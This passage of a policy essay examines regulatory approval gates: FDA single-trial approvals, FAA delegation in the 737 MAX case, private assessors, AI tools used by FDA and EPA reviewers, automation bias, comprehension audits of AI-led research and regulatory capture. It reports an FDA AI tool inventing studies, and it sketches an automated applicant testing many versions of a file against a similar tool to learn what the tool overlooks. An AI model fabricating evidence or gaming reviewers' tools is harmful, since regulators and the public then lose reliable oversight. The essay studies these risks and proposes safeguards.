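But past single-trial approvals often rested on unusually strong results. Bates and colleagues cite a study of drugs approved on one pivotal trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases. Every one of those trials had a p-value below 0.005. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the drug did nothing, and the usual limit is 0.05. A new single-trial default would carry much less risk if it kept this stricter standard than if it accepted the usual limit.

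Makary told reporters that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. He is right if the trial is big enough and the threshold strict enough. A single trial with as many patients as two ordinary ones could pass about 91 per cent of good drugs, compared with 81 per cent under the two-trial rule, while keeping a useless drug's chance of passing at the same 6 in 10,000. However, the company would still have to enrol about as many patients and might save little money, and the trial wouldn't reveal a flaw in its own design.

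Prasad and Makary expect their policy to cause a "surge in drug development". This is in tension with their argument that companies now choose candidates well, because a cheaper route to approval makes weaker candidates worth testing. Knowing how a drug is supposed to act also protects less if an AI system can produce a plausible explanation for almost any molecule.

#### The critics

Many of the objections concerned how the FDA made the decision. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials criticised the way the agency had developed and announced it. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant, said the policy appeared to undermine the agency's commitment to patients.

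Pazdur resigned as head of the drug centre in 2025 after disagreeing with Makary about reducing the number of trials. BioSpace's *Just Agree to It* reports that he said he had received a press release that already quoted him and was asked to agree to it. If his account is accurate, the agency's most senior drug reviewer had little say over how much evidence his staff should require.

American rules also require the FDA to seek public comment on major changes in how it interprets the law. The International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* argues that announcing such changes in restricted-access journals conflicts with those rules, because readers have no formal way to comment.

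#### What the acting leadership withdrew

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. In July, Representative Diana DeGette (2026), the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, said in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that when she complained about policymaking by journal article, the FDA replied that the announcements she had asked about were not guidance and did not communicate its policy.

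DeGette didn't name these announcements in her statement, so it's unclear whether the one-trial article was among them. The one-trial default seems to have survived either way, because the FDA had already put it into its June draft guidance through the normal procedure, after Makary had left. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reported that Diamantas didn't publish his letter to DeGette, which left companies and investors unsure where they stood.

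The June draft is more careful than the February article. Under it, the FDA expects either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or a single "highly persuasive" trial. Reviewers can still ask for a second trial, but the company may propose a different single trial that addresses their concern. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the burden could shift to the agency to justify asking for a second trial. For a reviewer with many files and little time, having to justify the request could matter as much as the formal power to refuse. The draft isn't binding, and the public could comment on it until 22 September 2026.

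### Thresholds that depend on prior evidence

The June draft also contains the most direct remedy for cheap candidates, which is to set the significance level according to the prior probability that the drug works. The FDA says the usual 2.5 per cent may not prevent enough false positives when a single trial tests a drug with poor prospects, such as one whose mechanism and target disease scientists don't understand well.

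This table, calculated from the formula above, gives the stricter level that would keep false approvals to 5 per cent, assuming one trial with 90 per cent power.

| Share of drugs that work | Significance level needed | Patients needed, compared with a 2.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 17% fewer |
| 30% | 2.0% | 5% more |
| 10% | 0.5% | 40% more |
| 5% | 0.25% | 59% more |

Even when only one in twenty drugs in a group works, a larger single trial needs fewer patients than two ordinary ones. Deciding which row applies is the hard part. Every company will argue that its drug is promising, so reviewers would do better to start from the record of similar drugs and depart from it only on good evidence.

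There is also a case for looser thresholds. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They calculate that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is 27.9 per cent, because the disease is usually fatal and they assume no therapy exists. Bates and colleagues object that such calculations ignore how companies would respond. At that threshold, if approval were worth $1 billion, a company could expect to profit from testing a useless drug whenever the trial cost less than $279 million. The FDA's draft allows some flexibility for serious diseases without good treatments, but says companies must agree the threshold with the agency beforehand.

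### Counting failed attempts

A strict threshold doesn't help much if a company can keep running trials. With a 2.5 per cent threshold, a useless drug tested separately in ten diseases has about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one. A fixed limit on attempts would be crude, since a first trial may have failed because the dose was wrong. It is better to weigh failed trials together with successful ones. Suppose one trial just reaches the threshold and an equally large trial of the same drug for the same disease finds no difference. If the drug were useless, combined results at least that favourable would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence would not meet the threshold.

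The FDA says in the draft that it will consider all relevant trials, and that a clear failure could cast doubt on a success unless the difference has a compelling explanation. Reviewers can do this only if they know about every trial, including the unfavorable ones.

Bates and colleagues make the more radical proposal that the regulator cap a company's earnings from a drug, and raise the cap as the evidence gets stronger. The caps would be set so that a useless drug lost money on average, however many rounds of testing the company ran. This would suit cheap trials, but the FDA has no power to cap profits. Its application fee of more than $4 million is a poor substitute, because a company pays it only after getting a good result. For a useless drug with a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, the expected fee is about $100,000.

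### Checking AI predictions against patients

If an AI model could reliably predict which drugs would work, reviewers could reasonably treat its predictions as prior evidence. But the company would first have to show that the predictions were accurate in patients, not only in laboratory tests. Similarly, a company that uses a surrogate measure must already show the FDA how a drug's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on patients.

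A fair test would have companies file each prediction with the FDA before the trial results were known. Reviewers could then see whether drugs with a predicted 60 per cent chance of success succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Reliably distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from the usual 40 per cent would take around fifty completed phase 2 trials, several times the number PitchBook counted. The test would also have to include the failures, and results often appear late. Kaplan found that companies and other sponsors took longer, on average, to post their results than the one year the law allows.

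## Who makes the judgement behind an approval

Only someone who understands the file can weigh a failed trial against a successful one, or judge how promising a drug was before anyone tested it. The official who signs an approval has rarely done all of that work. At the FAA, the manufacturer's own staff do much of it. In Europe, private companies certify medical devices, and a draft bill in the US Senate would give outside assessors a part in reviewing chemicals. Reviewers at the FDA and the EPA have also begun to use AI. Such help saves officials time, but it can leave them signing conclusions they couldn't have challenged.

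### Aircraft makers that check their own designs

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than fifty years. Under the current system, which dates from 2005, it authorises a company such as Boeing to run a unit of employees who act for the FAA while Boeing pays them. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers do the tests and analyses meant to show that a part meets the standards. If the FAA has delegated that check, an authorised representative in the Boeing unit decides whether the part complies. The FAA then reviews the unit's work, focusing on the greater risks, and issues the type certificate.

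The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything novel or critical to safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the delegated tasks included the plans covering the software later implicated in both crashes.

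That software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically in certain conditions. Boeing let it act on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly while the pilots fought to pull the nose up.

#### What did not reach the FAA

The committee found several occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important about the aircraft and apparently did not tell the FAA:

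- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
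- In 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating, and what bad sensor data would do to it. Boeing didn't properly address either concern.
- In 2017 and 2018, Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft on which the alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work. One representative knew.

Some of this broke no rule, because the representatives had no general duty to pass on what they knew. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

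In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed had full authority to refuse, but they were judging the earlier version of the software and did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 audit. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and that Boeing's representatives were not adequately independent. It also found that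 Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means an official could have completed every required step and still known too little about MCAS.

The FAA was badly placed to notice what it was missing. Its Boeing office had about 45 people, including 24 engineers, to oversee some 1,500 representatives. That was more than 60 representatives per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. An earlier audit had found that the problems FAA inspectors identified were often minor, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing its staff warned that checks after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design, and that FAA engineers had to provide a "second set of eyes" beforehand. Even when the FAA's experts objected, its managers sometimes sided with Boeing, as they did over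 lightning protection on the 787.

#### Why regulators delegate anyway

Delegation has a better record than the 737 MAX suggests. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines carried billions of passengers and had one passenger death, while manufacturers' staff did most certification work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Aviation authorities around the world also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft far better than any official could. If the FAA did all certification work itself, it would need thousands more engineers and would have to hire many of them from Boeing and its suppliers.

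Delegation seems to work well for familiar technology, where both sides know what can go wrong and the standards cover it. MCAS was a new function in an aircraft whose basic design dated from the 1960s. AI-driven research would presumably produce many more designs like that.

#### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains that the FAA may no longer delegate certification of a novel or unusual design feature of a critical component. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, the FAA must approve anyone a manufacturer has selected for its unit since January 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the law makes it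 illegal to put undue pressure on these employees or give them work unrelated to their certification duties.

These changes are sensible, but not all of them would have helped with MCAS. The ban on delegating novel features works only if the FAA recognises a feature as novel, and Boeing's staff had planned to present MCAS as part of an existing feature. The U.S. Code also now forbids the company or the FAA to stop a representative from talking to FAA staff, but in the cases the committee described, the problem was mostly that nobody was required to speak.

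A duty to disclose would address that more directly. The 2020 law requires makers of large aircraft to give the FAA safety-critical information and keep it up to date, and the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposes detailed rules for this. Such a duty would probably have brought the MCAS redesign to the attention of the officials dealing with the manual, provided Boeing recognised it as safety-critical and the right people at the FAA read the filing. The committee found that poor communication between FAA offices was part of the problem. Two of the inspector general's fourteen recommendations are still open, including one to update the rules on adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

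#### The powers Boeing has regained

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which cover individual aircraft rather than the design, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The agency renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years from June 2025 (FAA, 2025). From 29 September, Boeing could again issue certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA.

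Over eight months, inspectors found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates, according to FAA (2026). The agency therefore let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, and said its inspectors would spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

Alternating weeks is a better test than most regulators run before they delegate. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results and had good reason to be careful, so eight months of close attention can't show how Boeing's staff will behave in a few years, when a late delivery is costing the company money and fewer inspectors are watching.

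But having the government sign the approval isn't much protection in itself. The FAA was issuing the certificates for the 737 MAX in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new one in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft can't see bolts behind a cabin wall, so moving inspectors to where workers fit them may improve oversight, even though Boeing then signs the final document.

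### Private assessors

An outside assessor has no aircraft or chemical to sell, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may still want to please the company that chose it.

Under European medical device law, manufacturers hire the notified bodies that certify their devices, and a fraud involving breast implants shows the risk. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse, which was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with notice, and never examined the company's purchase records or the implants themselves. French health officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after a rise in reports of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the company's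 implants.

Poly Implant Prothèse deceived TÜV Rheinland, and it might also have deceived government inspectors if they had announced their visits. But the rules also allowed assessors to check very little. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, but had to act if there were signs that a device might not comply. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Newer EU rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

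The Senate's discussion draft on chemicals would also use third-party assessors, according to ChemLinked's *U.S. Senate Committee Examines Discussion Draft for TSCA Fee Reauthorization* (2026). Outside toxicologists could help an EPA that is short of scientists. Whether they would weaken oversight depends mainly on who chooses them and who makes the final decision. If the EPA picked the assessor, paid it out of fees and gave an official its full analysis, the assessor would be working for the reviewer. If the company hired the assessor and the EPA approved whatever it recommended, the EPA would in effect have adopted the European device model.

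As a middle course, the FDA accredits outside organisations to review some lower-risk devices for 510(k) clearance. Manufacturers choose and pay these organisations, but FDA staff still make the final decision. The value of that decision depends on how closely the staff examine the outside review. Re-reviewing a random sample of files from scratch would show whether the outside reviewers are missing things. It would also give them a reason to review every file carefully, since any file could be in the sample.

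### AI tools inside the authority

#### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA gave its staff a generative AI tool called Elsa in June 2025. Elsa can summarise documents and reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. The FDA said it was using the tool to speed up reviews of trial plans and to choose which factories to inspect. The agency said that by December more than 70 per cent of its staff were using Elsa voluntarily.

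That figure doesn't show how much reviewers rely on Elsa. Someone who uses it to tidy meeting notes counts the same as someone who uses it to summarise the safety data on a new drug.

In July 2025, CNN reported that Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. The report relied mainly on current and former FDA employees, most of them unnamed. Some found Elsa useful for notes and emails, but said they had to check its work so carefully that it saved little time on scientific questions. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other such models, could invent things. Makary, then the commissioner, said he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa.

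Elsa has probably improved since then, as AI models generally have. Invented studies are also among the easier mistakes to catch, because a reviewer who looks one up won't find it. Omissions are harder to catch. If a summary of 2,000 pages leaves out three cases of liver failure, nothing in the summary will make the reviewer suspicious, and finding the omission means reading the pages the summary was meant to replace. Making Elsa optional doesn't help much, because a reviewer who has a deadline and colleagues who work faster with the tool may feel they have little choice but to use it.

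#### Chemical review at the EPA

The EPA had similar plans. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) described two tools from the agency's internal list of AI projects, which grew from 17 projects in late 2024 to 103 by August 2025. An "AI Chemist Assistant" would search databases for information about a new chemical and similar substances, and might save hundreds of staff hours on each review. EcoVault would summarise scientific studies and answer questions about them.

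The search for similar substances can largely settle the outcome for a new chemical, because EPA scientists often estimate the hazard from its closest relatives. If the tool overlooks a toxic relative, the chemical will look safer than it is. Bhavik Bakshi, a chemical engineer at Arizona State University, told Borst there were still large gaps in the data such a tool would search. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, was more optimistic about the technology but thought specialists should be the ones using it while the agency builds trust in it.

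EPA policy forbids staff from relying on AI-generated answers without thorough verification. The American Chemistry Council, which wants faster reviews, also called for human review and for enough openness for outsiders to reproduce the results.

So far outsiders can't do that. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), the campaign group that had questioned the EPA's clearance of low-volume requests, asked the agency for records on its use of AI to assess chemicals. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the EPA said it had found only its 2025 list of AI projects and its final impact assessments for "high-impact" tools. It withheld the assessments, saying they were part of its internal deliberations. PEER and another group have appealed.

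White House rules call an AI tool high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as public health or rights. The existence of these assessments implies that the EPA uses, or is about to use, at least one tool that does more than fetch documents, though the tool may have nothing to do with new chemicals. The EPA also said it had no records in thirteen other categories covering general AI rules and its use of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the verification policy Borst reported, unless the wording of the groups' request did not cover that policy.

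### Whether people check what a machine tells them

A rule that staff must verify AI output assumes that they will notice when it is wrong, which experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed it was a mistake.

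Experts do better, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced classified 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

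A radiologist in such a study has minutes for each scan, while an FDA team has months for each drug. A statistician, a doctor and a toxicologist also all look at the same application, so one person's lapse matters less. There seems to be no comparable experiment on drug or chemical reviewers. An agency could run one cheaply by giving staff old files with AI summaries that contain deliberate mistakes.

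Accountability helps somewhat. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This supports having a named official sign each approval. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. If the same is true of toxicology, reviewers who train with an AI assistant may never gain the knowledge they need to correct it.

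#### Policies that assume oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require meaningful human input. Green concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency that bought it to the employee who failed to catch them.

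Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of human oversight has worked in tests. The public could then review the agency's case. In effect, the regulator would have to pass an approval gate for its own tools. The EPA's impact assessments might contain some of this evidence, but the public cannot review them while they are withheld.

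Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether a company meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules. One is a checklist, in which an auditor asks, for instance, whether the overseer has been warned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers never catch a mistake. The other is an experiment, in which overseers work with the system and researchers count the errors they catch. This gives direct evidence of how well they oversee it, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may no longer hold once the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

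### When AI strengthens a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of the serious faults in applications, and an AI tool catches 90 per cent. If the reviewer still reads the whole file and the tool's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, together they catch 98 per cent. If the reviewer looks only at what the tool has flagged, together they catch at most 90 per cent.

Even the lower figure is better than the reviewer managed alone. An agency that measured only its error rate could be satisfied even if its reviewers had stopped checking files themselves, and the public might be safer for a time. But nobody would then be able to notice if the tool got worse or if applicants learned what it overlooks. An automated applicant could learn this by testing thousands of versions of a file against a similar tool before submitting one.

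The 98 per cent is optimistic, because a fault that is hard for a person to see may also be hard for an AI model to see. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to trust it. The safest tasks to share with AI are therefore those reviewers already do well, though AI companies will be most eager to sell help with other tasks.

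How the reviewer uses the tool matters as much as what the tool does.

| Task | The reviewer is still judging if | The tool is in effect deciding if |
|---|---|---|
| Finding similar chemicals or earlier studies | The reviewer reads the originals and sometimes searches without the tool | The reviewer assumes the list is complete |
| Re-running the company's statistics | The reviewer can follow the method and repeat it | Nobody can explain why the two results differ |
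| Summarising a long file | The summary helps the reviewer find the parts to read | The reviewer reads only the summary |
| Recommending a decision | The reviewer writes down a view first | The reviewer must justify any departure from the recommendation |

Re-running statistics is probably the most valuable of these. The FDA already analyses companies' raw data itself, and AI could let it run many more analyses, such as leaving out one hospital at a time to see whether the result depends on it. Reviewers would learn more than they could alone, but that gain disappears if managers use all the time saved to assign them more files.

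### Testing whether approvers understand

Letting a manufacturer's staff judge its products makes sense only if the staff understand those products. AI companies can no longer take this for granted in their own research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, where "leading" means doing most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If an aircraft maker worked this way, the FAA would be delegating to engineers who had themselves delegated to a machine.

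Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human review is declining in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much as before. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the 2024 level for these changes, and to 36 per cent for changes made with AI. For 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to under 30 per cent.

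These figures may reflect the growing volume of code more than careless reviewing. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code by the end of the period. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. They may be working as hard as ever but have too much to read. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can study good code closely and have nothing to add. Still, the figures fit what one would expect of an overloaded approval gate, where the formal step remains but each line gets less attention.

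#### How an audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. Independent auditors embedded in an AI company would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team responsible. They would then call the team, at short notice, to a meeting of up to ninety minutes to explain what it built, why, how it can fail and what the results showed. The team could use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. Every important aspect would need an adequate answer from at least one team member, and the auditors would look for signs that the team understood the work when it approved it, not only after preparing for the meeting.

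The auditors could pass the work, pass it with conditions or fail it. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem. A whole unit could lose its authority to release after repeated failures. The audit would not count against individuals in performance reviews, to give them less reason to bluff.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* randomly chosen audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 25 per cent of projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If 5 per cent would fail, a 90 per cent chance would require 45 audits. Random audits are therefore likely to detect a general collapse in understanding, but they could easily miss one dangerous project that nobody understands, unless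 the auditors have some reason to pick it.

#### What nobody has tried yet

No company has piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of 22 audits over about three months, which would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the trial would count as a success only if they agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. That may be hard to achieve when grading something as subjective as understanding. If the trial found no failures, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

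The auditors' independence is another weak point, because they would depend on the company for access, and perhaps for income, as TÜV Rheinland did. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal mandate under which the company could not choose its auditor. They also don't expect researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. This is realistic, but it means a team could pass with the most worrying questions about its model unanswered.

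Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for AI companies, but the audits would also suit regulators. An inspector general could pick a recent approval at random and ask the officials behind it to explain, without AI, which evidence decided the matter and what would have changed their minds. Each audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time, so examining twenty approvals a year would take roughly half of one person's working year.

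Such an audit would quickly expose an official who had read only a summary. It would not necessarily have caught the mistake of letting Boeing remove MCAS from the 737 MAX manual, because the officials who allowed it might have explained their decision well on the facts they had. To find the redesign missing from those facts, the auditor would have needed access to Boeing's records as well as the FAA's.

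## Whether gates survive industry and political pressure

An official may understand an application perfectly and still approve it for a bad reason. Approval can be worth billions of dollars to a company, and politicians may want its products or factories quickly. If AI makes new products more numerous or more valuable, pressure from companies and politicians will probably grow.

### What counts as capture

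In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He reasoned that established firms prefer rules that keep out rivals to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the argument from the economist Sam Peltzman, that even if the FDA's requirements do good overall, large firms can afford them more easily than small innovators.

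Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits railway influence, although a legislature that wanted only to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones.

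Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler and his followers infer influence from the mere fact that an industry benefited. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry
- show that the industry deliberately worked for the change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

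They accept that this test will miss some real cases, because companies don't announce their intentions, but they think false accusations are more common. They distinguish weak capture, where the public gets less protection than it should but is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better to abolish the regulation or start again. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or less strictly enforced, usually to cut their own costs and only occasionally to keep out rivals. Corrosive capture is the more obvious danger for an approval gate that AI companies and drug makers find slow.

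Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed could serve as a measure of the public interest. This measure works well for identifying a regulator that ignores its statute, but it can't detect an industry's influence on Congress.

### How companies can influence a regulator

#### Information

A regulator learns most of what it knows about a product from the applicant. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules to suit businesses that commented, but not other groups. Businesses may have had too much influence, or their comments may have contained more useful facts. The study also looked at how agencies write general rules, which is different from judging a product.

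Drug approval is a more encouraging case. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, three were published as negative results, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA had judged that only about half did. An agency with a legal right to the data therefore depends much less on the company's account. The study can't show what companies kept from the FDA, or whether they designed the trials to favour their drugs.

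#### Fees

Drug companies' fees pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. In a 2002 report, the GAO compared drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began with those approved in the eight years after. Companies had withdrawn 3.10 per cent of the first group for safety reasons and 3.47 per cent of the second. Each percentage represents fewer than ten drugs, so the difference means little. The comparison also doesn't show that the fees are harmless, since only the worst mistakes lead to withdrawals.

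A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee gives reviewers little reason to approve it. The industry gets more of its influence when the fees come up for renewal every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay them. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose much of its staff. But the companies would then wait longer for decisions, which makes any threat to oppose renewal less credible.

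#### Future jobs

KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* describes a study in which Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 FDA reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Bien and Prasad couldn't identify later employers for another eight, so the true number may be higher. Kanter and Carpenter (2023), in *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation*, found that 32 per cent of appointees across the US health department between 2004 and 2020 left for industry, and that 15 per cent had come straight from it.

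These figures show where people went, but not whether they had been lenient beforehand. A doctor who specialises in judging drug trials has few other employers to choose from, and a reviewer who wants an industry job might do better by being rigorous. The best evidence of leniency comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when the firms were recruiting, and that the extra patents were of lower quality. But patent examiners decide largely alone, whereas an FDA reviewer who favoured a future employer would have to get the decision past a statistician, a toxicologist and a supervisor.

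People also move from industry into regulatory agencies. Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, who had both worked for the American Chemistry Council, took senior posts in the EPA's chemicals office in 2025. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, such a background is a reason to examine an official's decisions, but proof of capture has to come from the decisions themselves.

#### Elected officials

Carpenter (2002) studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA decided faster when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation or got more media attention. That could reflect political pressure or a sensible response to the diseases people most wanted treated.

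The Menaflex knee implant gives clearer evidence of pressure. The FDA had turned down its maker, ReGen Biologics, before members of Congress from New Jersey, the company's home state, took up its cause. In December 2008 the agency cleared the device over its scientists' objections. It admitted the next year that outside pressure had influenced the process, and in 2010 it concluded that it should not have cleared the implant. This satisfies most of Carpenter and Moss's test, because the company lobbied, the decision changed, and the FDA later called the result wrong. But they also require a consistent or repeated shift, which a single case can't establish.

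Politicians sometimes intervene against a product. The AI Now Institute notes that in 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overrode an FDA decision to make emergency contraception more widely available. No drug company had asked her to, so this was political interference without industry capture, but the agency's experts still did not have the final say.

### Disasters tighten gates, and complaints about delay loosen them

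The first national drug law, passed in 1906, regulated drug labels but did not require drugs to be approved. Since then, Congress has mostly strengthened approval requirements after visible harm and relaxed them when people complained about the wait.

| Year | What prompted the change | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Sulfanilamide poisonings | Safety evidence before a drug is sold | Tighter |
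| 1962 | Thalidomide | Proof that a drug works | Tighter |
| 1976 | Infections and deaths among users of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device | Approval for high-risk devices | Tighter |
| 1976 | Pollution by PCBs and other industrial chemicals | Notice before making a new chemical | Tighter |
| 1992 | AIDS and slow reviews | Fees, deadlines and accelerated approval | Mostly looser |
| 1997 | Complaints about delay | One drug trial can suffice, with confirmatory evidence | Looser |
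| 2007 | Vioxx | Power to order safety studies after approval; more published analysis | Tighter |
| 2016 | Industry and congressional demands for speed | Observational studies count for some decisions; some software exempt | Looser |
| 2016 | Long dissatisfaction with chemical review | A finding on every new chemical | Tighter |
| 2018 | Aircraft makers' complaints about delay | More delegation to manufacturers | Looser |
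| 2020 | The 737 MAX crashes | Less delegation of novel features | Tighter |
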